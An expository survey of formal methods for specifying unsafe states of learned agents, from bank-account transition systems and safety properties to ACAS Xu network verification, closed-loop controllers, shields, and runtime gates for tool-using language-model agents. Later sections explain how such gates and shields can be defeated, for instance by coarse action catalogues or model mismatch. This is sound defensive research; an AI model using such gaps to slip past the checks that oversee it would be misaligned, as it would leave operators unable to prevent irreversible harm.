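# Formal specification of unsafe states for learned agents whose internal state cannot be read

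## Error states in programs and in learned agents

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a mathematical description of which states or runs of the program are acceptable. People usually do this by describing the program as a set of states with transitions between them, marking some states as errors, and proving that no run reaches one. Engineers use this method on compilers, processors and railway signalling.

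A learned agent chooses its actions with a neural network, so its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include language models that run commands on a computer and neural controllers for aircraft and robots. Like a program, a neural network has an internal state, but nobody can say which numbers in it stand for which facts, so nobody can pick out the error states in the usual way. Researchers have tried several other ways to state what such an agent must never do. All of them borrow from the older theory of programs, which one small program is enough to introduce.

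### A program that can overdraw an account

Suppose an account holds 100 and a program receives two requests to withdraw 60 each. A guard allows a withdrawal only if the balance is at least 60. A state of this program is a pair consisting of the number of requests still waiting and the balance.

```
start:            (2, 100)
with the guard:   (n, b) -> (n-1, b-60)   if n >= 1 and b >= 60
without it:       (n, b) -> (n-1, b-60)   if n >= 1
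```

With the guard, the program goes from (2, 100) to (1, 40) and stops there. Without it, the program continues to (0, −20).

A transition system consists of a set of states, a set of starting states and a relation that specifies which states can follow each state. *Operational Semantics* (Rival, 2024) describes a whole processor this way. Each state consists of the program counter (the address of the current instruction), the contents of 32 registers and the contents of memory, and each instruction is a rule for moving from one state to the next. Many authors also label each transition with the action that causes it, such as "withdraw".

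A state is reachable if some run leads to it from a starting state. The guarded program has two reachable states and the unguarded one has three. An error state is one that someone has marked as forbidden. Here, that is any state with a balance below zero. The program is safe if no error state is reachable. In Rival's processor, a load or store at an address outside the program's memory leads to an error state, written Ω, which has no next state.

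A blocking state is a state with no permitted next step. Ω is defined to be one, but a blocking state is not always an error. The guarded program blocks at (1, 40) because it has correctly refused a withdrawal, while the unguarded program blocks at (0, −20) because it has run out of requests, after overdrawing the account. Miné (2018), in *Program Semantics*, notes that blocking states model both correct endings and program errors. Miné's test for the absence of run-time errors is that every reachable blocking state belongs to a set of "final" states where the program may properly stop. Whether the guarded program passes depends on whether the bank includes (1, 40) in that set because it accepts a refusal as a proper ending, or excludes it because it has promised to serve every request.

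Control engineers use "blocking" differently. Eclipse's *Reachability, deadlock, blocking and livelock*, a course module on controllers for machines, defines a deadlock as a state with no way out, and a blocking state as a reachable state from which the system can no longer get to any "marked" state, meaning a safe state such as a machine's idle position. A system can then be blocked while it keeps moving, for instance in a loop that never returns to idle. It can also be in deadlock without being blocked, if the state where it stopped is itself marked. Below, a blocking state is one with no permitted next step.

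### Invariants, and a guard that fails

Listing the reachable states works for a program with two. For larger programs, the standard tool is an invariant, a statement that is true in every reachable state. The usual proof shows that the statement is true at the start and that every permitted step from a state where it is true leads to another state where it is true. "The balance is not negative" passes for the guarded program because a step needs a balance of at least 60 and leaves at least 0. It fails for the unguarded program at the step from 40 to −20.

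This proof can fail for a true statement. The balance of the guarded program is never 30, because only 100 and 40 ever occur. But the unreachable state (1, 90) also satisfies "the balance is not 30", and one permitted step leads from it to (0, 30). The solution is to prove the stronger statement that the balance is always 100 or 40, which implies that it is never 30. Most of the work in such proofs is finding a statement strong enough that every permitted step preserves it.

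Invariants also show how easily a description of the state can leave out something that matters. Suppose that two processes, A and B, each withdraw 60 from an account, and that the check and the subtraction are separate steps. A checks the balance and finds 100, and then B does the same. B subtracts and leaves 40, and A subtracts and leaves −20. Both checks were correct when they ran, but the program still reached the error state. To describe this run, the state must include the step each process has reached as well as the balance.

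*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) gives a proof method for programs of this kind, which have too many possible execution orders to test exhaustively. The prover attaches an assertion to each point of each process, shows that each process's own steps respect its assertions, and then shows that no step of another process can make one of them false. The two withdrawals fail this last check. A's own steps establish that the balance is at least 60 before its subtraction, but B's subtraction then makes that assertion false. Lamport's own example was a buffer that holds a fixed number of messages, which one process fills and another empties. The invariant is that the number of messages stays between zero and the buffer's capacity.

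### Safety properties and bad prefixes

The same paper introduced the terms "safety property", for a statement that something will not happen, and "liveness property", for a statement that something must happen. Lamport later explained that these generalise two properties Robert Floyd had proved in 1967 for single-process programs, that they produce a correct result if they stop and that they do stop.

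Exact definitions came afterwards. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run as an infinite sequence of states (a run that ends repeats its last state for ever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A property P is a safety property if every run outside P has a point at which the matter is settled:

```
if run s is not in P, then there is an i such that
(first i states of s) followed by t is not in P, for every infinite sequence t
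```

A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable moment, and nothing afterwards can repair it. The finite run up to and including that moment, or any later one, is called a bad prefix. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) defines the term in the same way. For the property "the balance is never negative", the balances 100, 40, −20 form a bad prefix. A later deposit that brings the balance back above zero does not undo the violation.

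"The bank eventually serves every request" has no bad prefix, because after any finite wait the bank may still pay, so it is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a requirement like "serve every request and never overdraw" can always be split this way. The distinction matters in practice because a program that leaves both requests waiting forever satisfies "the balance is never negative", and so does an agent that refuses to do anything.

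### The property as a machine with an error state

Because a violation always shows after finitely many steps, a simple machine can watch for it. For the account, the machine needs only to count payouts of 60, and it needs no access to the balance:

| State of the machine | After "withdraw" |
|---|---|
| none paid | one paid |
| one paid | error |
| error | error |

The error state is absorbing, meaning that no action leads out of it. Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, state the check in its usual modern form. They compose the system with the property machine, so that the two move together on every action they share, and ask whether the error state is reachable in the combination. This turns a question about whole runs into one about reachability. The unguarded program and the machine move together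 from (2, 100) with "none paid", through (1, 40) with "one paid", to (0, −20) with "error". The guarded program stops at (1, 40) with "one paid", so the error state is unreachable.

Conventions differ on whether an error gets its own state. In *Recognizing safety and liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1987), the machine has no error state and no transition for the forbidden step, and the attempt to take that step is the "bad thing". *A Short Introduction to Process Theory* (Middelburg, 2016) represents a buffer holding too much data by an extra state with no outgoing transitions. The two conventions are equivalent for checking safety.

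Engineers often write properties in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "until". Kupferman and Vardi show that the size of a machine that catches every bad prefix of such a formula can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. They also show that it is enough to catch at least one bad prefix of every violating run, and that for the formulas people naturally write, a machine that does so is no harder to build than the ones ordinary model checkers use.

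The result of the check holds for the model, and the real system may differ from it. Shih and colleagues study a small manufacturing cell in which a machine puts finished parts into a buffer with room for one, and a controller decides when the next part may enter. In the model, the buffer never overflows. But if unloading fails and leaves the part in place, the controller still counts the part as unloaded and admits another, and the buffer overflows. Even in this small example, the real cell could differ from the model by any of 2^101 sets of extra transitions. Shih and colleagues used language models to pick out the physically plausible ones. GPT-5.2 listed 18 single transitions, and the controller could withstand 15 of them together.

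### Error states and the unsafe region

The bank now also takes a one-time fee of 50 from the account at midnight, which nobody can refuse. The holder starts with 100 and can either withdraw 60 during the day or leave the money alone.

- Error state: a balance of −10, after midnight.
- Unsafe region: that state, and also a balance of 40 on the evening before.

At 40 nothing bad has happened, yet nothing can prevent it any more. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, call a state unsafe if no policy, meaning no rule for choosing actions, can guarantee that the system avoids the fail states from there on. They compute the region by giving every state a value V, which is 1 for a fail state and otherwise

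```
V(s) = min over actions a of ( max over possible outcomes s' of a of V(s') )
```

A state's value is the value of its best action, with each action judged by its worst outcome. On the evening before the fee, a balance of 40 can only go to −10, so its value is 1. At 100 the holder can withdraw, which has value 1, or wait, which leads to 50 after the fee and has value 0. The minimum is 0, so 100 is safe. Schmalz and Jain call the withdrawal from 100 to 40 a fault, meaning an action taken in a safe state that can lead to an unsafe one. Because the formula uses the worst outcome, 40 would still be unsafe if the bank charged the fee only on some nights.

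The guard from the first program lets the fault through because 100 is more than 60. To prevent the fault here, it would have to require at least 110. A guard that checks only for the error state acts too late to help.

Bad prefixes depend only on the property, whereas the unsafe region also depends on how the environment behaves, so computing it requires a model of that environment. For example, the balances 100, 40 are not a bad prefix for "the balance is never negative", because the sequence could continue 40, 40, 40 forever. Only the rule about the fee excludes that continuation.

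### What is missing in a neural network

None of these definitions excludes a neural network, which is a program on an ordinary machine. Its weights (the numbers fixed in training) and activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) sit in memory, where the machine's owner can copy them. The steps from one set of activations to the next are also known exactly, since they are multiplications, additions and a few simple functions. Rival's Ω applies without change, so a network that loads from an address outside its memory is in an error state. But a network can avoid every such fault and still order a payment that the customer never approved.

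Kupferman and Vardi define a system as a set of states, the starting states, a transition relation, a list of basic propositions, and a labelling, which is a function that assigns to each state the propositions that are true in it. For the withdrawal program, the labelling only requires reading the second number and comparing it with zero. A neural network has the other parts but no labelling, because no known map identifies which activations, if any, mean "the balance is 40" or "the customer has agreed". Even such a map would at best give what the network has registered about the balance, which can differ from the actual balance in the bank's database.

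People say that a network's state "cannot be read" in three quite different situations, and the difference decides what a specification can use.

A company that rents a language model over the internet sends and receives text but cannot read the model's activations, which are on someone else's computer. Any unsafe state it specifies therefore has to be a state of something it can observe, such as its own files or the list of actions the model has requested.

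Anyone with a copy of the weights can record every activation at every step and rerun the same input as often as they like. They have the complete state, as they would with Rival's processor, but no labels showing what the activations represent. They can try to learn these labels from examples by recording activations in cases where the customer has agreed and cases where the customer has not, then looking for a pattern that separates them. The result is a statistical estimate that holds for cases like those in the examples.

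Even a good pattern may not behave like a register that holds one value, because its meaning can be spread out or shift with context. A network can store more facts than it has numbers by giving each fact a direction instead of its own number. For example, a network with two numbers can store three facts by representing "approved" as the direction (1, 0), "funds sufficient" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "account frozen" as (−0.5, −0.87), and adding up the directions of the facts that hold. The test for "approved" is how far the sum points along (1, 0). If only "approved" holds, the reading is 1. If "funds sufficient" also holds, the reading falls to 0.5, though the approval still holds. If all three hold, the sum is (0, 0), the same as if none did. This code works well as long as the facts seldom occur together, so a person who tests it only on ordinary cases will see nothing wrong. Real networks have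 thousands of numbers per layer and the interference is usually much milder, but a boundary drawn through their states to mark off the unsafe ones can shift with context in the same way.

### The transcript in place of the internal state

Language models offer a way round the missing labelling. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks that compute their activations from a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The weights θ stay fixed while the model is in use. The activations are therefore a function f(θ, h), where h is all the tokens so far, and the probabilities of the next token also depend only on θ and h. Software normally stores the activations for earlier tokens to save time, but it could discard them and recompute them from the text. The same text gives the same internal state, apart from small rounding differences between runs.

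An agent's transcript, the full record of prompts, tool calls and replies, can stand in for the internal state that nobody can interpret. Transcripts form a transition system in which each step appends either a token from the model or text from outside, such as the contents of a file the agent has opened. Because the model samples its next token at random, many transitions lead out of each transcript.

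A transcript only grows, so it contains its own history, and a bad prefix is then a single state of this system. One transcript is therefore enough to tell whether an agent has broken the rule "no payment without approval". But the system never returns to an earlier state, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 transcripts of a thousand tokens, which is too many to search for errors. Anyone who specifies unsafe states this way has to group transcripts by predicates, which are yes-or-no facts such as "write permission has been granted", and a person or program has to read the text to decide whether each predicate is true. A gate, which allows or refuses each action an agent proposes, can then check the predicates before every action, although there are some requirements that no gate can enforce.

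Text can substitute for the agent's internal state only if it is the text that the model actually processed. A log can lack instructions that the operator keeps secret or reasoning that the provider does not show. Some agents drop or summarise old text when the transcript becomes too long, so the full log then contains text that no longer affects the model. The substitution also fails if the model's weights change during a task.

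Even a complete transcript omits events that happen elsewhere. Suppose an agent looks up an account and finds a balance of 100, and then another customer's program withdraws 60. The agent's transcript still shows 100, so the agent pays out 60 when only 40 remains. A check on the transcript alone would approve every step. This is the same run as that of processes A and B, with the agent in the place of A.

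Schmalz and Jain, who study unsafe states for learned policies, define those states entirely in terms of the agent's surroundings. They treat a policy as a function from a task's states to actions and do not model what happens inside it. This assumes that the task's states are fully observable. Other researchers have defined unsafe states using the record of actions, a small state machine extracted from the network, the representation the network has learned, or a separate model of the world.

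Someone must decide which states are errors, wherever the state is placed. For Rival's processor, the range of permitted addresses determines them. For the account, the bank decides, and another bank might allow an overdraft of 500. The mathematics does not help with this choice. Alpern and Schneider require only that the bad thing happen at a definite moment, and they remark that "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined concepts. For an agent whose internal state nobody can read, it is an open question where to place the state and who decides which states are errors.

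## Unsafe flight states for a neural aircraft controller

The simplest way to define a learned agent's state is in terms of its surroundings. This works well for aircraft because the relevant facts are distances, angles and speeds.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. From the relative position, headings and speeds of its own aircraft and a nearby intruder, it issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees a second, a strong one by 3. The developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for certified avionics. Engineers then trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. The older certification method included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot rule out a bad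 advisory between the tested points.

### A property of one network call

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of a prototype of these networks. The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs, 300 hidden nodes in six layers, and five outputs, one score per advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

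One of the ten properties covers an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching:

```
inputs (feet, radians, feet per second)
  distance to the intruder          1500 <= ρ <= 1800
  direction of the intruder        -0.06 <= θ <= 0.06
  intruder's heading against own    ψ >= 3.10
  own speed                         v_own >= 980
  intruder's speed                  v_int >= 960
output
  "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score
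```

A relative heading of π, about 3.14, means the aircraft are flying in exactly opposite directions. The property applies to 42 of the 45 networks. The other three cover cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute.

This specification forbids an output, but the aircraft can still collide when the network satisfies it. They approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more from at most 1,800 feet away, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. If the two are at the same height, most of these inputs are in the unsafe region, where no advisory helps. The property is a sensible check on the network, but satisfying it is only weak evidence that the flight is safe.

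### How Reluplex finds a proof or a counterexample

Each hidden node computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. This function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), has two straight pieces. Fixing one piece for every node makes the whole network linear, so the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, can decide whether any permitted input gives the forbidden output. But 300 nodes allow 2^300 combinations of pieces. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden nodes.

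Reluplex runs the simplex method on the linear constraints and temporarily lets a node's output violate the ReLU function. It then repairs the violations one by one, and splits a node into its two cases only after repairing it five times. It also computes upper and lower bounds for each node, since a node whose sum can never be negative doesn't need to be split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the nodes settled all the others. If the search rules out every case, the property holds for every one of the infinitely many inputs in the box. Otherwise, the search ends with an input that violates the property.

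| Property | Networks | Result | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" at most 1500 | 45 | proved for 41, timeout on 4 | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all | 8 hours |
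| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |

Katz and colleagues attributed the counterexamples in the last row to the network, which disagreed with the lookup table there, and planned to fix it by retraining. They judged the behaviour of the 35 networks in the second row acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, so there the specification was wrong. The solver's output could not show whether the network or the specification was at fault.

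Reluplex also used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, with checks on the accumulated rounding error, so its proofs were not fully rigorous.

### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

The same ten properties became a benchmark in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 questions. In the 2026 competition each tool had 116 seconds per question. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, answered all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 46 questions, not counting start-up. In 2017 the proofs for the first property in the table above took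 an average of 2.7 hours per network. Some of the speedup comes from graphics processors, and much of it from a different method. The leading tools compute linear upper and lower bounds on the output over a box of inputs. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, they split the box or a node in two and try again.

Seven neural network verification tools competed on 25 benchmarks in 2025, and α,β-CROWN won, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 the competition grew to 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Vibecheck, which developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108. The largest network had 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved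 all 18 of the benchmark's properties for it.

These tools have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but the competition has no such check for a claim that no counterexample exists. In the longer term, the organisers aim to make tools produce proofs that another program can verify.

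### From one call to a flight

All of these results concern a single call of a network. A collision comes at the end of a flight, during which the system calls a network again and again and each advisory changes the next input. To describe that, the network has to become part of a transition system:

```
state:       position, heading and speed of both aircraft, τ, last advisory
one step:    1. compute ρ, θ, ψ, v_own and v_int from the state
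             2. pick the network for the last advisory and τ
             3. run it and take the advisory with the lowest score
             4. turn the own aircraft accordingly and move both aircraft on
error state: no vertical separation, and the distance is below a fixed limit
```

The last advisory belongs in the state because it determines which network runs next. The activations do not belong there, because the network computes them afresh at every call and keeps nothing. Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, write the step as one formula:

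```
x_next = h( x, g( f(x) ) )
```

Here f is the network, g picks the advisory from its scores and h moves the aircraft. Because the network is an ordinary function inside the transition relation, anyone who can evaluate f, or compute bounds on it, can reason about the flight without knowing what any activation stands for. The missing labelling is not a problem here, because the propositions that matter, such as "the aircraft are too close", are about x.

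Krish and colleagues used this form to ask how much sensor error it takes to cause a crash. They replaced f(x) with f(x + δ), where δ is the error in the readings, so the aircraft moves according to its true state while the network receives a slightly wrong one. For each state and advisory, a single-call verification tool finds the smallest δ that produces that advisory. The algorithm uses these results to build a tree of possible flights, always extending the branch that needs the least error. For the collision-avoidance system, it can also start at a collision and work backwards until it reaches a safe state, for which Krish and colleagues required two "clear of conflict" advisories in a row.

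Krish and colleagues tested four systems, including a collision-avoidance system derived from ACAS Xu, and found unsafe runs with sensor errors below 1% of each variable's range. For a given starting state and maximum flight length, their algorithm also guarantees that no error smaller than the one it finds leads to an accident. It gives no such guarantee for a whole set of starting states, because it searches those by sampling.

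### Neural agent-environment systems

*Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) gives a general definition of such closed loops. An environment consists of a set S of states and a transition function t, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The agent is a ReLU network f from states to actions. With a set I of starting states, they form a transition system in which the state after s is t(s, f(s)).

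One of their examples is a 1-kilogram cart on a track of length 10. The state is its position p and speed u, and at each step the agent pushes it for one second with a force a between −1 and 1. The new position is p + u + a/2 and the new speed is u + a, except that the cart stops if it reaches either end. Take a network that always outputs 1, and count reaching the far end as the error:

```
(0, 0) -> (0.5, 1) -> (2, 2) -> (4.5, 3) -> (8, 4) -> (10, 0)
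```

The cart reaches the error state at the fifth step.

A real environment is less predictable, since an intruder may turn left, turn right or fly straight on. In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) therefore let t return a finite set of possible next states. A state s' can follow s exactly when s' is in t(s, f(s)), so the runs from one starting state form a tree. They assume that t is piecewise linear, or made up of linear pieces, like the network, and note that such functions can approximate other environments to any desired accuracy.

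No algorithm can decide in every case whether one of these systems eventually reaches a given set of states, even when the environment is deterministic. The proof shows that such a system can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, whose memory is an endless tape of symbols. The state of the system holds the machine's internal state, the symbol under its reading head and two real numbers, one for the tape on each side of the head. If the tape to the right reads 2, 1, 0, 1, the number could be 0.2101. To move the head one place to the right, the system multiplies this number by ten to get 2.101, takes the 2 as the new symbol and keeps 0.101. This needs only linear operations and a choice between a few cases, so a piecewise-linear environment can do it while the agent does nothing, or a network can do it in a trivial environment. The system reaches the state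 "accept" exactly when the machine halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine halts.

The proof depends on real numbers with unlimited digits. A system that runs on 64-bit numbers has finitely many states, so its reachability problem is decidable in principle, but there are far too many states to list. In practice, no tool for this model is guaranteed to give an answer about flights of unlimited length.

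Questions about a fixed number of steps k are decidable. For example, the property "safe for k steps" requires every state on every path to be safe at steps 1 to k. Akintunde and colleagues translate such questions into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables may only be whole numbers. A node with input x and output y, where x lies between known bounds l and u, becomes four constraints with a variable δ that is 0 or 1:

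```
y >= 0     y >= x     y <= u·δ     y <= x - l·(1 - δ)
```

The constraints force y = x when δ is 1 and y = 0 when δ is 0. An encoding with one copy of the network for each step, linked by the environment's constraints, describes every run of length k from all the starting states at once.

The result applies only up to the bound. For the cart, a check with k = 4 would find no error.

Checking these properties also takes a lot of computation. Akintunde and colleagues proved that deciding their bounded properties is PSpace-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. They also proved that the problem is in coNExpTime, so whenever a property fails, there is evidence of the failure that a program can check in exponential time. The problem grows because the possible runs branch at each step. If the intruder has three options at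 each step, ten steps give 59,049 paths. But one bad path is enough to violate a plain safety property, so they check the paths in parallel as separate programs and stop at the first violation. They tested this on a variant of VerticalCAS, another collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

An invariant can still prove safety for runs of any length, even though no algorithm can find a proof in every case. In the VNN-COMP benchmark cersyve, the invariant is a neural network that marks out a set of states. The tools must prove that no state in the set breaks the safety constraint and that every step from the set leads back into it. The benchmark merges the environment, the controller and the invariant into a single network, so one ordinary verification query covers both conditions. Three tools settled all 12 instances in 2026, proving six and refuting six. The systems had between two and six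 state variables, so this is still a method for small models of the environment.

### Agents with memory

The argument that activations can stay out of the state depends on a network that keeps nothing between calls. A recurrent network does keep something. At each step it computes a vector h from the previous h and the new input x, and its action depends on h:

```
h_t = ReLU( A·h_(t-1) + B·x_t ),   with h_0 = 0
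```

Nobody knows what the numbers in h mean, but here they do influence what happens later. In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) remove h by unrolling the network. For a sequence of n inputs, they build a memoryless, feed-forward network that takes all n inputs at once. Each step has its own layer containing a copy of A, and the value in layer t equals h_t. They prove that this network's output equals the recurrent network's output for every sequence of length n. They then translate the unrolled network into linear constraints as before, and the specification refers only to states of the environment.

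The list of inputs replaces the hidden vector, just as a transcript can replace a language model's activations. Extracting a state machine from the network, which other researchers have done, is therefore unnecessary. But the unrolled network grows with every step, and a proof for sequences of length n does not cover longer ones.

### When the input is an image

The specifications above work because someone chose inputs such as ρ and θ that already have a meaning. Many controllers receive camera images instead. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020), Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied a network from Audi that computes a car's next waypoint and direction directly from an image. They wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering strongly to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. Steering strongly to the left is an inequality on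 the output, but the images in which the road bends right form a set that nobody can write as constraints on pixels. Photographs of the same bend at noon and at dusk differ in nearly every pixel, and a photograph of a straight road at noon may be much closer to the noon photograph of the bend than the dusk photograph is. Cheng and colleagues report that if the condition is dropped and every possible image is allowed, the solver always finds counterexamples, such as images without any texture, that experts reject because no camera would ever take them.

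Most image benchmarks avoid the problem by starting from one photograph and checking whether the output stays the same for every image close to it. The range can be tiny: in VNN-COMP's MetaRoom benchmark, a typical camera movement is a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof covers only the images close to one image of a bend and leaves other images of bends unchecked.

Cheng and colleagues instead trained a second network, which they call an input property characterizer, to recognise the condition. People label training images according to whether the road bends right, and the characterizer learns to reproduce the labels from the activations of a layer near the end of Audi's network, rather than from the pixels. The verification then covers only the last few layers. It checks whether any values of that layer make the characterizer output "bends right" and also make Audi's network steer strongly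 left. If there are none, the property holds, on two assumptions.

The first assumption limits the values the layer can take. Without this limit, the solver will usually find a spurious counterexample. Cheng and colleagues therefore recorded each node's smallest and largest values on training images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, and sometimes also the differences between neighbouring nodes. The proof covers only values within these limits, so a monitor has to check the layer while the car drives and warn if its values fall outside them.

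The other assumption, called perfect generalisation, is that the characterizer is right about every image, including unlabelled ones. No monitor can check this during driving, because the images have no labels then. If the assumption fails, the paper offers a statistical guarantee of 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that the road bends right and the characterizer misses it. This guarantee can be high even when the characterizer misses many right-hand bends. If 5% of images show a right-hand bend and the characterizer misses a fifth of them, γ is 1% and the guarantee is 99%.

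With these assumptions, they could prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right, but not that it never suggests going straight on. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the adjacent lanes, the characterizer did little better than chance. They attribute this to the late layers discarding information that does not affect the output. Unlike the specification for aircraft, this one depends on what the activations mean, which the characterizer learns from examples. Roboticists who learn failure sets from images rely on the same step.

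A VNN-COMP benchmark for an aircraft that taxis by camera keeps the condition in physical units by putting a generator, a network trained to produce camera images, in front of the controller. The combined network takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two inputs that represent variations in the surroundings. A specification can then use the distance and heading error directly, as it did with ρ and θ. Each of the 60 instances tests whether the controller's output stays close to a simple linear formula in a given range of positions. In 2026 nine tools settled all of them, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so they do not cover a wet taxiway with the sun in the camera if the generator never learned to draw one.

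## Unsafe file operations as facts about an agent's transcript

An aircraft's state is a short list of positions, headings and speeds, but a language model that works on a company's files has no such list. Whether its next command does damage depends on permissions, directories and earlier approvals, and the model chooses that command based on a transcript that can be any length. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, reduce the transcript to a few yes-or-no facts. From ordinary logs they then compute an upper bound on the probability that the agent does something irreversible. The bound holds only for agents that act through a gate, whose design comes from earlier work on reinforcement learning.

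### Shields

A reinforcement learning agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward, so it may do harm before it learns to avoid it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) put a gate called a shield between the agent and its surroundings.

One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and users draw off 0 to 1 litre a second. Opening the valve at 94 litres is already a fault because three seconds can add 6 litres, and so is closing it at 3 litres because three seconds can empty the tank. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres and closing it below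 4.

To compute these limits, a program combines a machine for the safety property, like the one for the bank account, with a coarse model of how the water level can change, which gives 602 states. It then treats the combination as a game in which the environment may make any move the model allows, and finds every state from which the controller can avoid the error state forever. All other states form the unsafe region. The shield allows an action exactly when every possible result lies outside that region.

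A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before each choice, or check the chosen action afterwards and replace it if it is unsafe. Checking afterwards also works for an agent that has finished training. Neither method uses the agent's internal state. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent was a neural network that received only images of the screen, while the shield took the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers from the game's simulator. With the shield, the agent performed as well as it did without it and never broke the two rules about when to surface.

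The shield depends on the coarse model. If the real tank does something that the model excludes, the computation counts the game as won, and the shield allows every action from then on.

Nobody has a model of a company's file system that gives the probability that a call will fail or have side effects. A shield that forbids every call with any chance of harm may forbid most calls. Baheri and Wei therefore accept a small probability of harm and use logs to check that the agent stays below that limit.

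### From transcripts to states

An engineer first chooses the predicates. The file-system example has four: the agent is in the protected directory, it has write permission, it has confirmation for the change, and a destructive call has occurred. A map φ turns each transcript h into a state φ(h), which is the list of the four predicates' truth values. Four predicates give at most 16 states, however long the transcript grows. Grouping many detailed states by a few facts is called predicate abstraction.

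The actions are types of tool call, such as "read" or "delete". A type can include a class of arguments, such as "delete in the production directory". One special action, HALT, hands control to a person and ends the task.

The method rests on four assumptions:

1. The predicates suffice to predict the next state. Given the current state and the action, the rest of the transcript does not change the probabilities of what happens next.
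2. Harm is irreversible. Some states are unsafe, and no action leads out of them.
3. Stopping is always possible. From every state that is not yet unsafe, HALT leads to a safe final state.
4. The surroundings do not depend on which agent acts. The same action in the same state has the same probabilities for every agent.

The first assumption turns the loop of agent and tools into a finite Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. The agent can still use its whole transcript to decide what to do; only the environment's response has to be predictable from the predicates. Other programs that change the same files can be treated as chance events if they act at a steady rate, because the probabilities must not change over time.

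The second assumption means that one state records the whole violation, just as a bad prefix stays bad whatever follows. The third is harmless for most tasks, but it fails when an agent is halfway through moving a database, because stopping then may do damage.

Describing actions too coarsely can easily break the fourth assumption. If the catalogue contains a single action "delete" and the agent in the logs deleted only temporary files, deletion looks harmless, and the same gate can let a different agent delete the production database. The action or the predicates have to include the path.

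### A bound for the worst agent

Suppose for now that the probabilities P are known. Let V_k(s) be the highest probability of harm that any agent behind the gate can cause from state s with k calls left. It is 1 in every unsafe state and 0 after HALT. In every other state it is 0 when no calls are left, and otherwise

```
V_k(s) = max over permitted actions a of
             ( sum over next states s' of P(s' | s, a) · V_(k-1)(s') )
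```

In the bank example, the formula for the unsafe region took the minimum over actions because the question was whether some policy could stay safe. Here the agent may be careless or hostile, so the formula takes the maximum. Baheri and Wei prove that no agent can exceed the resulting value, even one that uses its full transcript or acts at random.

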